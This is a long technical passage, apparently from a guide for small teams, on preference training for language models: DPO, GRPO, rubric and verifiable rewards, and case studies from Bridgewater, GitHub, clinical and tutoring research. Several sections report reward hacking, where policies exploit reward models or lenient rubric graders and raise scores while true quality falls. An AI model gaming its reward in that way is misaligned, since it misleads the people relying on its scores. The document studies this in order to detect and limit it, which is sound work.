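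$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Every quantity in the loss is easy to compute from the two models and the two replies. The policy also serves as the reward model, because its score for a reply is $s_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times its log-probability ratio. The loss has no separate KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint is built in through the reference model.

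Partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy might give the chosen reply in one of the support team's pairs 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gave it, a log ratio of +2. It might give the rejected reply 0.37 times the reference probability, a log ratio of −1. The implied scores are then 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$, down from 0.69 before training, when both log ratios were zero.

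The policy now implies a 57% chance that an agent would prefer the chosen reply, so training continues to widen the gap between the two probabilities. For a given $\beta$, each pair is weighted in proportion to the probability the policy still assigns to the wrong choice, here about 43%. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order therefore get more weight than pairs it has already learned. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

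The two log ratios would have to differ by 10 to imply a 73% chance, which would change the relative odds of the two replies by a factor of about 22,000. In a 100-token reply, this takes a shift of only about 10% on each token, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With $\beta = 0.5$, the original log ratios of +2 and −1 would already give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. A higher $\beta$ lets the policy fit the agents' choices while staying closer to the reference model.

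A low loss doesn't guarantee that the chosen reply has become more likely. Log ratios of −1 for the chosen reply and −4 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.3, but both replies are then less probable than before. The lost probability has gone to other replies, possibly ones that no agent has seen. This happens often in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments are described below, found that some decline in the probability of chosen answers was associated with better output, and that quality suffered only when the decline went too far.

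### When a small team would choose DPO

DPO suits a team that already has its preference pairs and doesn't want to build a reinforcement learning system. It needs only the policy and a frozen reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the paper appeared in May 2023, but people found the right data and settings only around the autumn. They were mainly surprised by how low they had to set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.

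If the agents compared drafts from another system, the 2023 paper recommends first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred replies, so that its output is close to the text in the pairs when preference training starts.

The main loss with DPO is feedback on what the new model writes, because DPO trains on fixed pairs. If the model starts writing promises of refunds that the company doesn't offer, and no pair contains such a promise, nothing in the training corrects it. DPO also doesn't produce a separate reward model, which the team could have used to rank several drafts before sending one.

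Ziegler and colleagues measured how much fixed data hurts performance in reinforcement learning by comparing a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs with one that they kept retraining on the policy's latest outputs. Retraining made no difference on simple style tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh data about two-thirds of the time, and the policy trained with fixed data often made factual errors. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because results varied considerably between training runs.

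Continuous labelling had its own problems. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time the researchers identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's judgments. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead. A small team can do the same with DPO by having labellers compare the latest model's replies in each new batch.

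### Early experiments on style and summaries

The first tests of preference training on language models, in 2019, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues asked hired labellers to choose the most cheerful continuation of a passage from a novel or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive one. After the model was trained on about 5,000 choices, labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices produced no clear improvement. In the cheerfulness task, labellers also preferred its text 77% of the time to that of a model trained against an existing automatic classifier of product reviews instead of human choices.

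Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles, and the results looked excellent at first:

| Labellers compared the trained model's summaries with | Preferred the trained model: Reddit | Preferred the trained model: news |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by the original model | 96% | 91% |
| Summaries by a model trained with SFT only | 97% | 80% |
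| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row of the table suggests that the small 2019 model had mostly learned to copy, not to write better than the people who wrote the reference summaries. It copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labellers liked summaries even more when they simply copied the source's opening sentences.

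The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and labellers can spot one much faster than they can check a paraphrase. When the researchers examined 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained with SFT only, so labellers who favoured copying were also favouring accuracy. On Reddit summaries, labellers and researchers chose the same one of four options 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and about 60% among the researchers themselves. The training succeeded in teaching the model the labellers' preferences, including a preference for copying that the researchers hadn't intended.

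Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the first, set out in 2020 to fix the labelling. They trained the labellers, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout. When choosing between two summaries, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries in large batches and used larger, GPT-3-style models.

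Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with SFT. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the advantage. After the researchers adjusted for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter version to the references about 65% of the time. That version also summarized news articles well, although it had been trained only on Reddit posts.

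The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, so the researchers couldn't also collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. The experiment shows that training on comparisons beat SFT on summaries written by Reddit users, but it didn't test SFT on equally expensive examples by trained writers. A company that can afford either one can't tell from this study which is the better use of its experts' time.

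### Optimising too far

Stiennon and colleagues used real labellers to show how reward hacking, also called over-optimisation in this setting, sets in. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the predicted quality kept rising while labellers judged the summaries to be worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

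Mapping this effect in detail takes far more judgments than people can affordably supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

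The true score first rose and then fell, following a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain under reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Close to the start, the first part dominates and the policy improves. Further away, the second part takes over. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe and raised the peak.

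Random error explains only part of this. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error, and that the two have equal variance. A reply that scores two points above average will then be only one point better on average, because half of its lead comes from error. Such error makes the gains smaller than predicted, but it doesn't reverse them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause. One likely cause is that the policy starts to produce text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's errors are systematic.

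Two of their results matter for small projects. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times instead of once didn't help. Those comparisons covered a wide range of instructions, so a narrow task may need fewer. The KL penalty also acted much like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the true quality was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

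DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a low $\beta$, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, and it also relied more on length to raise its implied score. Adding a correction for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

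For a team using DPO, the more worrying result is that the usual training statistics, the loss and the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly, indicated little about how good its summaries were. A support team would do better to save several versions during training and have its agents compare the replies each version writes.

A newer study asks how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, and the allowed KL divergence, $K$. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

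$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, the policy misses some of the possible improvement, and if it is larger, the policy has moved further than the comparisons can support. The allowed distance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, and ignoring constants, this means that going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 raises the ceiling by about 13%.

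Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted the results closely, even when a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so it is safer to conclude only that returns diminish steeply. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work. For now, a company has to find the safe distance for its 5,000 judgments by testing.

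### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues tested whether DPO adds anything on a narrow professional task. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, picked the version of each that did best on a small development set, and then trained those versions further with DPO. Both stages used the same questions and correct answers, but DPO also used a wrong or worse answer to each question.

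| Task (training / test examples) | Measure | Llama 3: original → SFT → SFT + DPO | Mistral: original → SFT → SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary tract infections (300 / 200) | F1 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Doctor or assistant should answer (1,300 / 200) | F1 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52* → 0.66 |
| Urgent or not urgent (1,300 / 200) | F1 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
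| Open-ended exam questions (4,095 / 410) | Accuracy | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarising hospital discharge notes (4,500 / 300) | Score from 1 to 5 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

(*The paper gives this figure as 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another.)

DPO brought a statistically significant gain over SFT in seven of the ten comparisons. It brought no significant gain on the infection task, where SFT's score was already nearly perfect, or for Mistral on urgency. The two methods differed most on deciding who should answer a patient's message, where SFT hardly changed either model's score and DPO then raised both substantially.

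Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words and answers, while contrasting good and bad answers teaches more complex patterns. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it. In the two message-sorting tasks, the wrong answer adds no information, because anyone who knows that a message is urgent also knows that "not urgent" is wrong. The benefit there must therefore come from how DPO uses the labels. More SFT probably wouldn't have produced the same benefit, since the researchers had already trained until validation error levelled off.

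GPT-4 generated the infection cases, and physicians corrected and labelled them. For the exam questions, the rejected answers were wrong options picked at random. No clinician chose between two of the model's own outputs in any of these tasks.

The summary experiment used no human judgment. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, the older and weaker Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 also graded the results. The gain of about 0.1 points from DPO may mean that the models learned to write more like GPT-4, and it is weak evidence of what doctors would find useful. The message-sorting results are better evidence for a hospital because they use real messages and a physician's labels, although each test set had just 200 messages.

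DPO took two to four times as long as SFT, but the extra time was small in absolute terms. On the infection task, a thousand training steps took 50 minutes on a single GPU, compared with 20 for SFT. A team that has already collected labels for SFT can usually produce the wrong answers without more labeling, so trying DPO as a second stage takes little extra work.

### Two experiments on tutoring

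Teaching is an attractive case for preference training because general models tend to give the answer when a good tutor would give a hint. In two recent experiments, researchers used DPO to train small models as mathematics tutors. Both experiments used preferences from other models, and neither measured real students.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, wanted to reward a tutor's messages for what they achieve as well as how they sound. They took conversations in which crowdworkers tutored students simulated by GPT-3.5. At each point, they gathered several possible next messages, one from the human tutor and the others from GPT-4o and two smaller models.

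Each message received two scores. A separate model, trained to predict students' performance in such conversations, estimated the chance that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o graded the message on a teaching rubric covering accuracy, progress, finding the student's error, giving a useful hint, not revealing the answer and encouragement. The researchers averaged the two scores and kept pairs of messages whose averages differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produced 9,662 training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, which had first learned to imitate GPT-4o's messages.

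| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Rubric score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The DPO model raised the predicted success rate mainly by asking for smaller steps. In one conversation about selling strawberries, a student had confused income with profit. The human tutor said that the strawberries had cost money too and told the student to try again. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total. The DPO model asked the student to divide 50 by 2 to find the cost of half a dozen. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 84% after the DPO model's message, compared with 59% after GPT-4o's.

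This could be good teaching, or a way to raise the score by asking easy questions. The evaluation can't show which, because the same models produced both the training preferences and the final scores, a setup that hides over-optimisation. Scarlatos and colleagues report that the tasks usually, but not always, involved more than simple arithmetic.

Two university students also judged 50 points in the conversations. On average, they ranked the DPO model first for the likelihood of a correct reply and gave it the highest rubric score, 8.55 compared with 8.07 for GPT-4o. But the students barely agreed with each other, so the result is encouraging at best. The correlation was 0.06 between their rankings and 0.15 between their rubric scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

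*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) focuses on replies to a student's wrong solution. Language models generated the student solutions. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each one, and GPT-4.1 then made five worse versions, each with one fault, such as a factual error, a failure to notice the mistake or a final answer given away. This gave 29,390 pairs with known faults, which is more controlled than choosing among whatever replies are available. However, many replies that GPT-4.1 had supposedly made less clear turned out to be harmless paraphrases, so the researchers gave those pairs half the weight.

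The researchers trained two Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, first with SFT on almost 200,000 tutoring turns and then with DPO. GPT-5 checked 1,000 replies from each model for factual errors. The original Qwen3-8B passed 13.7% of the time. When the model was given the correct solution and told whether the student was right, its pass rate was 59.7% after SFT and 60.1% after DPO. The researchers noticed that it often copied wrong numbers, so they made 20,000 more pairs in which the rejected reply had altered numbers and ran DPO again. This raised the pass rate to 70.1%, whereas the first round of DPO had raised it by only 0.4 percentage points.

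DPO made results worse in some versions. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 84.4% after SFT to 66.7% after DPO, and Qwen3-8B fell from 55.6% to 39.2% in a version whose input showed whether the student was right but not the correct solution. Most of the decline was in replies to students who had solved the problem correctly, where GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 92.5% to 63.2%, probably because every preference pair was about a wrong solution. A model trained on thousands of examples in which the better reply points out a mistake may start to find mistakes that aren't there. A support team that collects comparisons only on complaints could have the same problem with ordinary questions.

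Ten people, including professors and graduate students in language processing, also compared replies in 35 conversations. They preferred the SFT model to the original Qwen3-8B in 67.6% of cases, but the DPO model to the SFT model in only 35.3%. Because they could rate two replies equally good or equally bad, the 35.3% doesn't mean that DPO made the replies worse, but it is weak support for adding DPO. They preferred the final DPO model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, mostly because GPT-5 tended to give away the answer. With so few conversations, that margin is too small to rank the two with any confidence.

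Automatic judges' ratings were no more conclusive. GPT-5 rated 76% of its own factually correct replies as giving the student something to do next, while a small model built to evaluate tutors gave that rating to 20% of them. Petukhova and colleagues say they measured the quality of replies, not learning, which would require a controlled study that tests real learners before and after they use the tutor.

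## Reinforcement learning on expert labels and rubrics

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on what it writes during training, so every new output needs a score. On some tasks, a team can produce that score without training a reward model on preferences. Suppose the travel company wants a model to sort messages into "refund due", "no refund" and "ask a manager", and experienced agents have already sorted 2,000 of them. The model reads a message, reasons about it and gives a verdict. A few lines of code compare the verdict with the agents' label and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

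A full reply to a customer has no single correct version, so experts can write a rubric for it. A grader, usually another language model, then checks each reply against the rubric. The policy has no learned preference model to exploit, but it can still exploit wrong labels, loose checks and missing criteria.

### GRPO with four answers

Most of the projects below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a form of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. GRPO estimates the expected reward by averaging the scores of several answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need an extra network trained to predict that reward. The original version took its scores from a learned reward model, but the algorithm works with scores from any source.

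Take a message that the agents labelled "refund due". The policy answers it four times:

| Answer | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund due | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | No refund | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Ask a manager | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | No refund | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

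Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in an answer, including the reasoning before the verdict, gets that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens of answer 1 more probable and those of the other three less probable, then repeats the process with new messages and new groups.

*RePO* (2025) points out that if all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the message. Messages that are far too easy or too hard therefore waste computation. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to messages that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. Some versions, including Bridgewater's, only subtract the mean.

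The policy often takes several update steps on the same batch of answers. To stop it moving too far, GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between each token's current probability and its probability when the answer was sampled. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over all tokens, minus a KL penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer stops gaining once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. A common word can go from 50% to 60% before it reaches this limit, but a rare one can only go from 1% to 1.2%.

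*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how this limit hurt training. Rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in a model's reasoning, hit the limit after the first update and then stopped contributing to training. The Chinese developer MiniMax replaced the limit with CISPO, which caps the weight of each token's update without dropping any tokens. On competition maths, CISPO matched DAPO, another GRPO variant, in half the training steps. MiniMax kept CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), and Bridgewater also adopted it.

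### Bridgewater's document filters

Investors at Bridgewater have to decide every day which documents are worth reading. The firm's June 2026 project with Thinking Machines covered six small parts of that work:

- whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional
- whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates
- whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
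- whether a research document contains anything besides recurring boilerplate, and on which page the new material ends
- where the boilerplate begins in a document
- where the boilerplate begins in an email

For example, the investors counted an article about US shares falling after a tariff threat as relevant, but not one about Donald Trump and Greenland.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy with prompts that only stated the tasks. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the questions. For example, a small company's stock market listing is financial news, but it rarely interests an investor who follows whole economies, so the experts had the models sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation did not improve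 it further. The best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

The first training labels came from vendors whose annotators were not investors, and models trained on them did poorly. When the team read the models' reasoning, it found that the labels were often wrong. The team then trained a model on the flawed labels, ran it on the same examples, and sent investors only those where the model's answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, the example is probably hard or mislabeled. This method saves expert time, but it can miss errors that annotators made consistently, because the model learns to make them too.

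Plain GRPO raised Qwen3-235B from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below the best prompted model. The team then made three changes. They drew each batch from a single task, rotating through the tasks. They replaced the original loss with CISPO. They also lowered the reward when the policy's probabilities moved away from those of a "teacher" model. Every 20 steps, the current policy became the new teacher if it had the best validation score so far. The teacher therefore works much like the reference model in a KL penalty, except that it improves during training.

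| Version | Accuracy on six tasks | F1 on three classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 73.5% | 89.0% |
| Final recipe | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Final recipe without alternating batches | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| Final recipe without CISPO | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Final recipe without a teacher | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| Final recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% | 89.4% |

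The final model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best prompted model, and running it cost 13.8 times less per task because it is much smaller. The cost figure doesn't include training or the experts' time.

Training beat prompting only when all three changes were used. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy below 78.2%, and a firm that had stopped at plain GRPO would have concluded that prompting was better. Two of the versions missing one change scored below plain GRPO. Either the changes help only in combination, or results vary a lot between training runs. Bridgewater reports no error bars or sample sizes, so it is hard to tell which.

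Half of the tasks involve finding where boilerplate starts or ends, which is closer to a house convention than to the investors' taste that the post presents the model as learning. Plain GRPO had already brought F1 on the other three tasks to 89%, so much of the later gain in accuracy probably came from the boilerplate tasks.

The project is good evidence that training can teach a model one firm's standards more accurately than its experts could write them into a prompt. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because the post gives no result for SFT on the same corrected labels. It also doesn't show that better filtering leads to better investments. The comparison predates the general models of autumn 2026, so the 6.5-point lead could have shrunk. Bridgewater argued that newer models were improving slowly on these tasks, because GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 but was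 only slightly more accurate. The Decoder adds that the comparison isn't independent, because both companies have a commercial interest in it.

This is learning from human feedback in a loose sense, because the investors judged documents, and the model's answers were used only to identify labels that needed rechecking.

### Correcting the answer key

Bridgewater didn't measure how much the corrected labels helped, but a related project on database queries did. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), a University of Illinois team, with a Bridgewater researcher and Bridgewater funding, trained models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual reward is 1 if the model's query returns the same result as an annotator's reference query, and 0 otherwise.

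Experts checked about 2,500 training examples from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and found errors in 61% of them. More than half of the reference queries were wrong. One question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query looked for tweets with more than 10. About 91% of the errors flagged by an AI reviewer were real, but it caught only a quarter of all the errors. The experts therefore examined each example before reading the AI's report. A second expert checked every initial correction, and about 16% failed.

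Training Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on the original examples lowered its accuracy on one expert-checked test by 7 points. Training it on the corrected examples raised its accuracy by 7 points, although the original set was nearly four times as large. The model had learned the annotators' mistakes. For example, many reference queries failed to remove duplicates, and in one experiment a model trained on uncorrected data removed them properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Bridgewater AIA Labs (2026) rechecked the data behind an earlier claim that models could learn well from entirely wrong labels, and found that some of those labels were correct.

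Correct labels didn't make the reward reliable, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck. In one case, the model averaged the prices of individual items instead of order totals, and the results matched because every order contained a single item. In a pilot run, a program that tests whether two queries are equivalent rejected 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward, and this share didn't fall as the model improved. Zhu and Choi cut the reward for rejected queries to 0.8 instead of 0, because the program sometimes fails. They also penalised the model for skipping the definitions supplied with a question, such as "sodium-free" meaning exactly zero sodium. Together, these changes added 2.8 points on one version of the test and 3.8 on another.

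The finished model scored 93.0% by voting among 16 attempts, and people scored 92.96%. The human figure comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so the comparison is approximate. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s at roughly seven to eight times the cost.

Human feedback plays a smaller part here than in the document project. Experts corrected the answer key and designed the checks, but no one judged the model's queries during training. The more useful result for a company is probably that training on 2,500 carefully checked examples helped the model, while training on thousands of unchecked ones made it worse.

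### Turning criteria into a reward

For open-ended answers, experts can list what a good answer must contain and how much each item matters. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into rewards. A grader marks each criterion $c_j$ as 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

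One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. Consider an answer that does the sum properly and then recommends all 780:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
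| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the severity of the condition | 0.3 | Yes |
| Covers the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

A lenient grader would give the answer 2.7 of 5.3 points, or 0.51, even though it recommends five times the safe dose. GRPO would still push the model away from this answer if others in the group got the dose right. But if every answer in the group recommended 780, the most thorough one would get a positive advantage. A team could prevent this by making a few criteria compulsory, so that an answer that fails any of them scores zero.

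In the main experiments, the grader did better when it read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark than when a formula added up the items. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a generic rubric for every question. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from good reference answers, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics made without reference answers. It scored 23.9% when trained with overall ratings that used no rubric or reference answer, and 20.4% after SFT on expert answers. Experts may therefore not need to write every rubric if they supply or approve good answers. The test also scored answers by rubric, which somewhat favoured the rubric methods.

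### When the grader is wrong

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both in training and in their main evaluation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study from the same company, Scale AI, shows why that is risky. The study compared several graders with the majority verdict of three much stronger models on each criterion. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority 83% of the time on medical answers and 76% on science answers, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time on both. The three stronger models matched human experts about as well as experts match one another.

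A company that checks a grader against its own experts should count wrongly passed criteria separately from wrongly failed ones, because the policy can learn to repeat whatever the grader wrongly passes, while a wrong fail slows learning. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 20% of the science criteria and wrongly failed only 4%.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each grader, keeping everything else the same. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising while the scores given by the stronger models levelled off. The researchers also measured how many of the criteria the grader had newly started to pass were rejected by all three stronger models. In medicine, that share grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrong passes, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one.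 Splitting such criteria seems an easy improvement, though the study didn't test it.

The second problem was in the rubrics, and a better grader didn't solve it. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and used models as judges throughout, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

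Human experts judged the results more favourably in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta. A model extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and Qwen3-30B learned to write research plans while a frozen copy of itself graded them against the rubrics. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plans to the original's 70% of the time. They also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

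Several precautions may explain the difference. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words because early versions had grown much longer. The grader also checked each part of a plan against general guidelines, including one on overlooked flaws. A stronger model monitored progress, and after about 120 steps its scores no longer rose with the grader's, so the researchers used the version from step 100. Even so, the grader rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient while the stronger model rated them as less and less so. The experts agreed with the stronger model and found the trained model's plans more feasible only 36% of the time.

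A panel of strong models agreed only weakly with the experts' majority verdict on individual comparisons (a kappa of 0.30), though both favoured the trained model overall. Model graders can therefore show whether training is improving the model, but they are a poor substitute for experts in deciding which of two plans is better.

In both studies, models wrote the rubrics and gave the scores, and people only checked them, so neither study trained on human judgments of outputs. Both are still evidence about how rubric rewards behave, and a company whose experts write the criteria would face the same problems.

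The method is cheap to try. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria, and grading cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.77 to 0.83 by the third pass through the data, then fell. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so rubric training doesn't always lead to longer answers.

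### GitHub's changing criteria

A fixed rubric can't cover every undesirable behavior that a policy develops. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), adding new criteria during training improved benchmark results by up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics. GitHub staff do something similar for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit.

GitHub first trained on pull requests, finished changes submitted for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an untuned one. Pull requests leave out abandoned attempts and the moments when a model should suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and used them for SFT, which produced the first model that beat the untuned ones. A smaller, carefully selected set of edits worked better than a larger one.

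SFT showed the model good edits but not what made an edit bad, and it needed examples with a known next edit. Reinforcement learning removed both limits. A large reasoning model grades each suggestion by written criteria, which cover whether it is correct and how easy it is to read on screen. Staff regularly study the suggestions for new kinds of unhelpful edits and update the criteria.

People therefore supply the demonstrations and keep revising the standard, but a model gives every reward, so human feedback shapes the reinforcement learning step only indirectly. GitHub compares its best candidate models with the current model on a small share of real requests. In the November 2025 test, programmers' acceptance rate was 26.5% higher than before, and they hid suggestions 25.6% less often. The new release also showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and responded faster, so these figures can't isolate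 the effect of the grader.

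## Reinforcement learning on users' reactions

At GitHub, a model gives every reward. A company with enough users can instead base rewards on what people do with each output. For example, a programmer accepts a suggested line or keeps typing, and a customer says thanks, asks for a human or stops writing. Such implicit feedback costs little to collect and comes from people doing real work. The company also doesn't have to simulate its users. Coding models usually train in simulated environments, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) points out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. But users don't mean their actions as judgments, so the company has to decide how much reward each action should earn.

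### The training loop

Cursor trains two products this way. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. One round of Composer's training goes like this:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users.
2. The code editor records how they respond.
3. A data pipeline turns the responses, which come from billions of tokens of interaction, into rewards.
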